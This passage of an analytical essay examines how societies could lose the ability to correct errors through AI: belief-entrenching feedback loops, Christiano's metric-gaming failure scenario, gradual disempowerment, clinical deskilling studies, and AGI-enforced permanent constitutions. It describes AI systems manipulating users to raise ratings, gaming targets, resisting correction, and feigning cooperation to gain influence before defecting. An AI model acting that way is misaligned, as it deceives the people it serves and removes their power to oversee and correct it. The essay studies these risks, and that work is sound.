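Trust would also have to stay high. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where trust differs between people and changes slowly, but only if the product always stays above 1 by some margin. If it fell to 0.9, borrowed confidence would shrink by a tenth with each circuit while private evidence kept accumulating, and beliefs would return to the truth. Unlike the earlier model in which damage weakens correction, this one has no point of no return. Lock-in would last only if something else kept people from withdrawing their trust, such as having lost the skills to manage without the chatbot.

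Training can also entrench beliefs without any double counting, even with only one user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that treat a person's preferences as fixed. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two rounds. A system that maximises his initial preferences would not show him the theories, but if he already believed them at the start, it would keep showing them to him. The paper calls this "reward lock-in".

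### Simulations with AI agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of equations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both a group of 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, including that population decline is good for future generations and that US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave a view, and the simulated people revised their beliefs according to the level of trust set in their instructions. A larger model, GPT-4.1, then placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

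Disagreement fell on all four topics. In the Ginsburg simulation, the agents began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The other groups also finished near 0.9 or 0.1, and the pattern held across eight runs.

The simulation's design made agreement likely. The instructions told agents that the authority had expertise, encouraged them to update their beliefs, forbade them to call the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Requiring an unambiguous stance may explain why the groups finished near the extremes. No outside evidence entered the simulation, so the agents had no chance to correct a mistake. The topics were also largely matters of opinion, so it is hard to call any final position false.

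Such results can depend heavily on a detail, as an earlier version that Qiu and colleagues discarded shows. Simulated users and a chatbot tutor shared a list of 100 statements, to which the users kept adding. In two of three runs, the list collapsed into a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The collapse stopped occurring when Qiu and colleagues no longer cut the list back to 100 items. They concluded that this forced forgetting was the main cause, which is a different hypothesis from the feedback loop.

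Simulated agents are an uncertain guide to how people behave. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether agents in a simulated social network rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly, as people tend to do. The results varied by model, and the surrounding posts appeared to affect ratings as strongly as the statement itself.

### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share their data. Their version covers about a year from April 2023 and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated because their first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others.

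A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". Software then arranged the concepts in a tree, with single concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. For any two concepts, the smallest branch that contains both shows how closely related they are. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* the number in that branch, the paper's main measure, lineage diversity, is

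*D* = 1 − log E[*T*/*B*] / log *T*

where E is the average over randomly chosen pairs of concepts. *D* is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. A score of 0.5 corresponds to concepts that all fall within about one 2,300th of the tree.

Closely related pairs have a large influence on this score, because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. If one pair in every 100 was identical and the rest were unrelated, *D* would be only about 0.3. A burst of repeated requests could therefore lower the score a lot, even if few people had changed their views.

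Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model. The results were more consistent around the dates when the website switched to a newer version of either model. Qiu and colleagues fitted separate curves to the periods before and after each switch and compared the curves' slopes at the date of the switch, a method called regression kink design. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date suggests the switch caused it.

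They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users to see whether individual users changed over time. This analysis controlled for each user's identity, the date, language, the length of prompts and conversations, the share of use on GPT-3.5, how far each user was through their period of activity, and a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. The table gives the results for lineage diversity and for topic entropy, a standard measure of how evenly conversations spread across topics. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

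| Test | Lineage diversity | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo | Down, *p* < 0.05 | Down, *p* < 0.05 |
| Switch to January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Down, *p* < 0.05 | Down, *p* < 0.05 |
| Switch to January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo | Down, *p* < 0.05 | Up, *p* = 0.06 |
| Same users after each additional switch | Down, *p* = 0.07 | Down, *p* = 0.035 |

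The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but the kink tests detect changes in slope, and the paper gives no overall figure for their size. In the analysis of individual users, each additional switch lowered topic entropy by 0.106, about a tenth of the standard deviation left after the controls. All six versions of that analysis showed a decrease, but only two were statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.035 and 0.030. Neither meets the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that researchers often use for six tests.

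### Other explanations for the fall

The people who used WildChat's website, and their reasons for using it, changed a great deal. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that requests to generate text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 per cent of WildChat tasks between March 2023 and August 2024, while simple factual queries fell from 32.2 to 16.6 per cent. A shift this large could alter the range of concepts in the conversations without changing anyone's beliefs. They followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that trends across all users were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users.

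The main strength of the kink design is that slow turnover of this kind would not produce a bend on a particular date. But a new version can attract different users, or encourage new uses, as soon as it arrives. The control for identity helps only partly, because WildChat identifies users by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share and one person may change.

Habit could also narrow what people write. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that their ways of phrasing requests settled within a handful of sessions. Wording that users tried early recurred 5 to 50 times as often. This can happen without the chatbot learning from its users. Qiu and colleagues control for each user's progress, which should remove some of the effect of habit. Zhu and colleagues also found that people who moved from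 GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment again, so changing the model can also make behaviour more varied.

The largest gap in the argument is that Qiu and colleagues do not measure how much of each new version's behaviour came from newer human data. They assume that OpenAI trained each version on such data, from people broadly similar to WildChat's users. A new version may also differ in its style, its abilities or the requests it refuses, and any of these could change what people ask. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they are not yet certain why diversity fell. To establish the cause, they suggest randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

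Later evidence on diversity is mixed, and none of the later studies repeats the kink analysis. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The diversity of topics per person rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. On the usual logarithmic scale, this is like going from about three equally common topics to five or six. The increase shows that a new model need not narrow what individuals talk about, but it does not refute the lock-in hypothesis, because people's views can become more alike even while each person discusses more topics.

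In the same histories, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for how to continue the conversation rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent. This is some evidence of growing influence, but someone who follows such a suggestion has not necessarily adopted a belief.

### Spreading errors and losing dissent

A fall in diversity does not show that anyone is mistaken. In the formal model, agents also come to agree when the product is below 1, but they agree on the truth, so measuring disagreement alone cannot distinguish this outcome from lock-in. The WildChat measure is even less direct, because it records which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may use nearly the same concepts, and a population could discuss hundreds of subjects and be wrong about all of them.

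A year of conversations also cannot show that a change is permanent. A change in the trend that lasts for months might reverse when the next chatbot model is released or when people move to a different service. In the formal model, error becomes permanent only under the assumption that trust stays above the threshold.

Under the rate definition, a loop that spread errors would raise the rate of worsening, and one that removed dissent would lower corrective capacity. The experiments mainly concern dissent. The simulations measured how far disagreement fell when no new evidence was available, and the WildChat analysis measured the range of subjects, which is only loosely related to dissent. Neither measured the number of false beliefs or the harm they caused, or tested how quickly a group would abandon an error after seeing good evidence against it, which would be the most direct measure of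 corrective capacity. Qiu and colleagues recognise this last gap and propose simulations in which agents receive empirical evidence as well as the authority's opinion.

Earlier research on group problem-solving, cited in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), gives independent reasons to think that losing dissent would slow correction. Groups do better when members develop possible solutions separately before they converge, and limiting contact between subgroups helps protect this variety. Japan gave Chinese reformers an outside example in 1898. Competing chatbots might provide outside examples today, but only if their answers differed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different companies' models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, although *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026)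 has since re-examined that evidence.

Developers may be able to reduce double counting through training. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to teach language models to change their estimates when they receive new evidence but not when they receive the same evidence again through another route. In a simulated feedback loop, this reduced the amplification of beliefs. To use the method on real conversations, developers would need to know which of their users' opinions originally came from a chatbot, which users seldom record.

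## An economy run by AI on measurable targets

A society can also lose sight of its mistakes by judging itself on figures that AI systems have learned to improve. Paul Christiano described this danger in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). In this scenario, AI systems raise profits, reported safety and other official figures without rebelling, while people gradually lose the things those figures once tracked and the power to get them back.

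The scenario depends on a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning would widen the gap because it improves systems by trial and error on a huge scale.

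People would therefore give AI systems targets that stand in for what they want. At first, a better score would usually mean a better result, but eventually the systems would find ways to raise the score without helping people. Companies would make money by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Advisers would convince investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't.

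At first, people could respond by choosing better targets and banning the worst abuses. As the economy grew more complicated, this work would also become too hard for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that needed measurable targets of their own. Attempts at correction would then go wrong in the same way as the rest of the economy. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and any country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

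Human officials have already produced a small version of this. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, reported crime in New York was at one point down by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Reported crime, the target, had become a poor measure of actual crime, but it still bore some relation to it, and people eventually discovered the manipulation.

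Whether Christiano's scenario fits the rate definition depends on what counts as harm. Clarke thinks Christiano probably had in mind a world better than today's, in which human values are one influence among many and people get only a small part of what the future could have offered. If harm means lower welfare, such a world might not get worse for a long time. It does get worse if harm means people losing the power to steer their own society, so that measure is more useful here.

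### Five obstacles to regaining control

Christiano's post doesn't make clear why people could not take back control later. Clarke gives five reasons, and each describes something that either makes conditions worsen faster or weakens a society's ability to notice harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out.

Collective action problems mainly make conditions worsen faster. A police chief may suspect that a crime-prediction program is biased against people of colour. But if the department spends money on fairness instead of lowering recorded crime, its crime figures may rise and the chief's career may suffer. Companies and governments face similar pressure to adopt AI before their rivals do. These problems also make correction harder, because one department or company that stops alone changes very little. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, questioned the police example,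 because people who understood all the consequences might still prefer less crime with a biased program to more crime with biased officers.

Regulatory capture makes agreement harder. People who profit from AI systems have money to spend on fighting restrictions. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while officials were trying to introduce new regulation. Such lobbying makes harm more difficult to correct but does not itself create new harm.

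Ambiguity makes harm harder to notice. Defenders of the system could point to rising incomes and falling complaints, while critics might have only a vague sense that life could be better. Clarke adds that AI could spread misinformation, and that social media recommendations may worsen echo chambers, where people rarely encounter reasonable opposing views. Ambiguity also makes collective action harder, because people who disagree about whether a problem exists will not share the burden of solving it.

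Dependence makes a remedy harder to carry out. Clarke asks readers to imagine research showing that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. Governments would look for ways to modify the grid, and some people would try to discredit the research, but hardly any country would give up electricity. If AI systems replaced most doctors, lawyers and managers, societies would probably close many of the schools that train people for those jobs. Farming, an older example, may have made people's lives worse for thousands of years, but farming communities had grown too large to live by hunting and gathering and had lost some of the skills needed to do it.

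The AI systems themselves could make correction harder and conditions worsen faster. A system that maximises a target has a reason to resist changes that would lower its score. An AI police service whose only task was to minimise complaints by the end of the day might better protect people who did not complain. A more general system could distract its opponents with other issues or cut funding for research into better systems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". At that point, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want people to reverse the change.

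The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a more sudden kind of opposition. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only because that is the best way to gain it. They would stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. People might also lose control quietly, if military leaders gave an order one day and found that nobody carried it out.

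Shah considers dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in, and the other three obstacles relevant but less important. Clarke's argument supports this ranking, since the first three obstacles explain why a response might come late and the last two why it might never succeed. In the earlier stock-and-flow model, too, a point of no return appears only if damage reduces the capacity for repair. Dependency has this effect because the more work people hand over to AI, the fewer of them can take it back. The first three obstacles still matter because delay gives dependency time to grow.

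Clarke is unsure whether rapid change would help or hurt. Governments tend to ignore problems that develop slowly, as they did with climate change. Rapid change would produce clearer warnings but leave less time to act on them, and institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

### The Māori and the British in New Zealand

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. When James Cook arrived in 1769, the only people living there were Māori, usually estimated at around 100,000. By 1872 the British, who had different values, had a large say in the country's future.

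Muskets spread through New Zealand by trade with European ships in the early nineteenth century. The northern chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and returned through Sydney with several hundred muskets. His forces then raided tribes across much of the North Island, many of which had few guns or none. Every tribe had to arm itself or risk destruction. To get muskets, people grew potatoes, raised pigs and spent long hours preparing flax for rope, trading about a ton of fibre for each gun. Historians usually estimate that the Musket Wars killed about 20,000 people. The fighting declined in the 1830s, when most of the surviving tribes had guns.

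This was a collective action problem, since each tribe was safer with muskets but all of them would have been safer if none had any. But trade also gave Māori iron tools and new crops, and in the 1840s and 1850s their farms supplied much of the food eaten in Auckland. In 1840, when only about 2,000 Europeans lived in the country, around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. The English version transferred sovereignty to the British Crown, while the Māori version gave the Crown a right to govern and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. A chief in 1840 had good reason to be unsure whether the British presence was a danger or an opportunity.

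The balance changed as settlers arrived and bought land. Clarke describes an 1848 purchase of over 30 per cent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, although other estimates put the area nearer 20 per cent. By about 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. That year, several North Island tribes chose a Māori king, partly to stop further land sales. They had found a way to act together, but the government treated the movement as a threat and in 1863 sent troops into Waikato, the centre of the king's support. The New Zealand Settlements Act of the same year let the government confiscate land from tribes it considered rebels, and it took more than a million hectares. From 1865 a new court converted shared tribal ownership into titles held by named individuals, which settlers could buy more easily.

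Māori held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860, about 40 per cent in 1890 and 9 per cent in 1939. The Māori population fell to about 42,000 in 1896, mostly because of introduced diseases, which have no counterpart in Christiano's scenario. Clarke finds three of the five obstacles in this history: collective action problems during the musket trade, ambiguity about whether contact was beneficial, and opposition once Māori tried to regain control. Shah thought the case was surprisingly similar to how he expected AI to go wrong.

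Later events complicate the comparison. After years of Māori protest, the New Zealand parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 allowed it to examine claims going back to 1840. The tribunal mostly makes recommendations, and the government then negotiates settlements with each group. Waikato-Tainui in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1998 each received a formal apology and a settlement worth NZ$170 million. The settlements total more than NZ$2 billion, which most estimates put at no more than a few per cent of the value Māori lost.

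If the harm is loss of land, the case seems to have met the rate definition for about a century. It no longer does, because Māori now regain more land and money through settlements than they lose. But the losses slowed partly because so little land remained, and Māori still hold only about 5 per cent of the country under customary or Māori freehold title. The redress is strong evidence that conditions are not permanently worsening, but much weaker evidence against broader lock-in, since nobody expects the descendants of settlers to leave or Māori to recover sole control over the country's future.

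Redress also required the winning side's cooperation. Māori could vote, march and appeal to a treaty that many other New Zealanders had come to regard as binding. AI systems built to raise a score might not respond to such pressure. But people choose the targets that AI systems pursue, so a society adopting AI has an early chance of correction that Māori never had, since they had no say in what the British wanted.

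### Losing an economic role

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed a related scenario called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small advances in AI. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI systems replace workers and then take over economic decisions. They produce more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit psychological weaknesses. Governments run by AI become very effective but leave little room for citizens to take part. These institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually the change becomes irreversible.

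The economy comes first in this argument because people's economic usefulness gives them power elsewhere. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, so they have reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI provides both the revenue and the force, governments have less reason to do so, and strikes and tax revolts lose their effect. Economic usefulness has also limited how harmful a culture can become, because a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or surviving would lose ground to others. A group whose AI systems did all its work could hold such beliefs and still prosper.

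The Qing dynasty fell when soldiers and educated families it depended on turned against it. A government that needed neither could ignore much more discontent. Gradual disempowerment would therefore make society less able to correct the damage, even if every citizen noticed it and agreed on what to do.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI at Forethought, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that human wages would disappear but points out that people would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which films and books to pay for, so AI could dominate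 the supply of culture without controlling demand.

Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects a few people to gain great wealth and power, rather than everyone losing power. He also doubts that competition would disempower this small group. There are only dozens of leaders across the United States, China and the main AI companies, and if their AI systems told them the truth, they would foresee the danger and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans by AI systems that do what their makers intend.

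One of the original paper's authors replied that ownership is less secure than Davidson assumes. Property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people without wages would rely even more on a government that no longer needed them. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how it collects or spends money. AI systems working for a government might similarly serve the institution instead of the politicians nominally in charge. Culture also shapes what people want, so AI systems that produced most of it could influence the demand that Davidson relies on.

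Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A defender of the paper replied that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone who lost them in a fully automated economy could not. This is a strong reply because it concerns the ability to recover after something has gone wrong. The comparison with kings is less convincing because, as another participant in the debate noted, English kings did not drift into powerlessness. Parliament's supporters executed one king and overthrew another, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind.

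Davidson argues that people could solve these problems as they appeared, which is the part of his criticism most relevant to the rate definition. He reasons that slow change would give people time to understand what is happening, capable AI could help them respond, and a threat to everyone would give everyone a reason to act. He therefore expects correction to increase as the damage grows, whereas Clarke's account of dependency implies that it would eventually decrease. Davidson acknowledges that his view depends on the AI systems being honest enough to help. He also sketches a version of the scenario that he found more convincing than he expected, in which many companies compete to sell AI systems, customers prefer the ones that flatter them, and warnings about the future become unpopular.

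Jedlička objects that Kulveit's scenario, like a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh about accumulating harms from AI, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Both describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people threatened by a technology usually organise, argue and sometimes fight. Expectations of powerful AI could set off such conflict before the technology arrived, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it might still fail. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, though he thinks most would be poorly directed. The tribes that chose a Māori king lost most of their land even though they were well organised and knew what they opposed.

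### Evidence of dependence on AI

Researchers can partly test whether dependence on AI makes problems harder to correct by measuring people's skills. Kim and colleagues, in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that lock-in through dependence has already begun for individuals, societies and nations. They warn that a service failure or an international conflict could suddenly cut people off from systems they rely on. They support their argument with detailed scenarios, which show how dependence might spread but not how far it has spread already.

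The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen and switched on automatically on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

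The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so poor training is unlikely to explain the fall. But they were still using AI on other days, so the study does not show how well they would have performed if their clinics had stopped using it.

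The study also cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced AI, so heavier workloads may explain some of the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find.

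The decline may also have been less dangerous than it sounds. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers don't show a serious effect, but they are too small to rule one out.

A Norwegian trial tested what happened when doctors stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

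| Doctors | Before AI | Later examinations without AI | Use of AI during the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% | On other days |
| 6 experienced doctors, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% | None |
| 7 less experienced doctors, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% | None |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. While using AI, the less experienced doctors had found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations, but the experienced ones did no better than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any drop in unaided performance from working with AI may fade after doctors stop using it. If so, dependence of this kind would be fairly easy to reverse. But their trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced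 doctors also performed only a few colonoscopies in the final period.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. It also covers evidence on how well doctors supervise AI. In one trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. In another, doctors trained to understand AI still followed mistaken advice from a model. The first result gives hospitals a reason to remove doctors from diagnosis, and the second suggests that doctors who remain may not catch the model's errors.

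Colonoscopy is also a mild example of Christiano's worry about targets. In a trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, but the gain was mainly in small growths. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer or died of it. Doctors use the detection rate because higher rates have been associated with fewer later cancers, but that link might weaken if software raises the rate mostly by finding growths that would have done no harm. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against the software because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

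All these studies concern doctors who learned at least the basics without AI. Trainees who use it from the beginning are closer to the situation Clarke has in mind. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors who had trained either with AI or conventionally, and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, and these trainees still entered a profession full of people who could work without AI. Clarke is concerned about a later stage, when hospitals have stopped training doctors because AI does the job and nobody is left to teach the next generation.

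## A constitution enforced by AI

In Christiano's scenario and in gradual disempowerment, people lose the power to correct mistakes without anyone planning it. A government could also use AI to take that power away deliberately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how in *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill restates their argument as a thought experiment in his essay for Forethought.

Suppose that after the invention of AGI, one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily, and its leaders want to make a constitution permanent. They take four steps:

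1. They train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could govern directly, or the leaders could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. They store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
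4. As later AI systems learn and change, they reload the original AGI to check that the newer systems still have the original goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. The constitution could be long and complicated, and it would not have to be tyrannical. It might require democratic decisions, ban weapons of mass destruction or make everyone revere a particular religion.

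### How the steps remove past sources of change

Governments have fallen because of foreign intervention, the deaths of their leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. The first step addresses the deaths of leaders. A written law records only a little of what its writers thought, and later generations have to guess the rest. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technology invented after they died. An AGI could discuss thousands of borderline cases with the founders before they died, and it would not age or leave power to an heir with other ideas. China's examination system, by contrast, had to train new people in every generation.

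Using AI to enforce a constitution would address the risk of rebellion. If loyal machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the government could no longer fall to a mutiny like the one that brought down the Qing dynasty.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme case in which a human-level AI watches each citizen all the time. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year per citizen. The price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade, so by 2032 the annual cost per citizen might be between $300 and $15,000. They think a dominant power could manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

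The stored copies protect against accidents and natural disasters. If a fire or an earthquake destroyed one copy, the others could replace it. The largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sun for years and crops fail, but machines running on nuclear power would not need crops.

Reloading the original guards against gradual changes in values, including changes caused by new technology. None of the four steps prevents foreign intervention, which the thought experiment rules out by assuming that one power already dominates. MacAskill thinks lock-in could also begin without such a power. A single country could make its own constitution permanent, which would affect the whole world if the country later became dominant or kept a lasting share of power. Two countries could also have AI enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's military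 AI closely enough to confirm its loyalty to the treaty.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is feasible, without claiming that anyone is likely to build it. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but not that it is more intelligent than people. They also assume that somebody solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

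They expect a dominant power to face a fairly easy version of that problem. It could make do with human-level systems, spend heavily on testing them, and ban more capable but less reliable AI. If nobody solves even this version, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to rule the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid. They are less sure that AI systems' goals would stay the same, because they cannot identify and rule out everything that might change those goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve it by stopping all economic and technological progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at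 least 20 per cent.

They also accept that the choices people make now may not matter much. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar moral views if they thought for long enough. On the other hand, values might become stable with little deliberate effort once technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying and AI systems could serve any goal equally well.

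### Error correction by majority vote

A computer stores information as separate digits, so it can restore a damaged copy exactly. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that disagree with the majority. The information is lost only if most of the copies fail before the next comparison.

Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, the copies fail independently, and operators repair them once a year. With five copies, a majority fails if at least three do. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the yearly chance of a majority failing is about 10 × 0.001³, or 1 in 100 million. The table shows the risk over a million years, and its last column adds a 1 in a million chance each year of an event that ruins every copy at once. All these failure rates are invented.

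| Copies | Chance that a majority fails in a given year | Chance within a million years | Chance within a million years with a shared failure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 64% |
| 11 | 5 in 10 quadrillion | 5 in 10 billion | 63% |

Six extra copies reduce the risk from independent failures by a factor of about 20 million, but they have almost no effect on the risk from a shared failure. To keep that risk below 1 per cent over a million years, the yearly chance of a shared failure would have to be under 1 in 100 million. The argument for stability therefore depends mainly on whether failures are independent.

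Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is fair to assume that copies fail independently from small hardware faults, but not from larger events, such as a meteor destroying everything on a computer. To guard against such events, they would spread copies around the world and eventually through space. Large accidents are also easy to notice, and operators who know which copies are damaged need only one intact copy. With five copies and the same failure rates, the chance that all five are lost in the same year at any point in a million years is about one in a billion.

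A shared failure rate of 1 in a million a year is not especially pessimistic. Ord estimates the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or about 1 in a million a year. An AI civilisation would have to be much hardier than ours to be confident of lasting a million years, and Finnveden and his co-authors argue that it would be. They are less sure about cyberattacks, because a single attack might cause damage everywhere in a centralised world, which it could not do in a divided one.

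The amount of storage needed is a smaller problem. Finnveden discusses a scheme that uses 25 bits to protect each bit of information. He thinks a civilisation that protected all its data this way would be at a serious disadvantage against competitors, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, would take few resources.

### Changes that copying cannot prevent

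Error correction keeps a system's data intact, but the system can still change its goals because of what it learns. An AGI that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to learn about new inventions and new kinds of dispute. If its goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, this learning would not change them. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can alter, and an AGI's might be too.

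*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions. A regime could frequently reset most of its AI systems and have less experienced copies supervise those that need to remember more. For important decisions, it could load several fresh copies of the original and give each the arguments in a different order. If the copies disagreed, their answers would depend partly on how the arguments were presented, and the regime could choose a safer option.

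A fresh copy still has to learn something about the modern world before it can judge a modern dispute. The regime then needs to tell a change in values from a sensible response to new facts. One test is to give a less informed copy an accurate summary of what the better informed copy wants. If the less informed copy is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the better informed copy's values have probably drifted.

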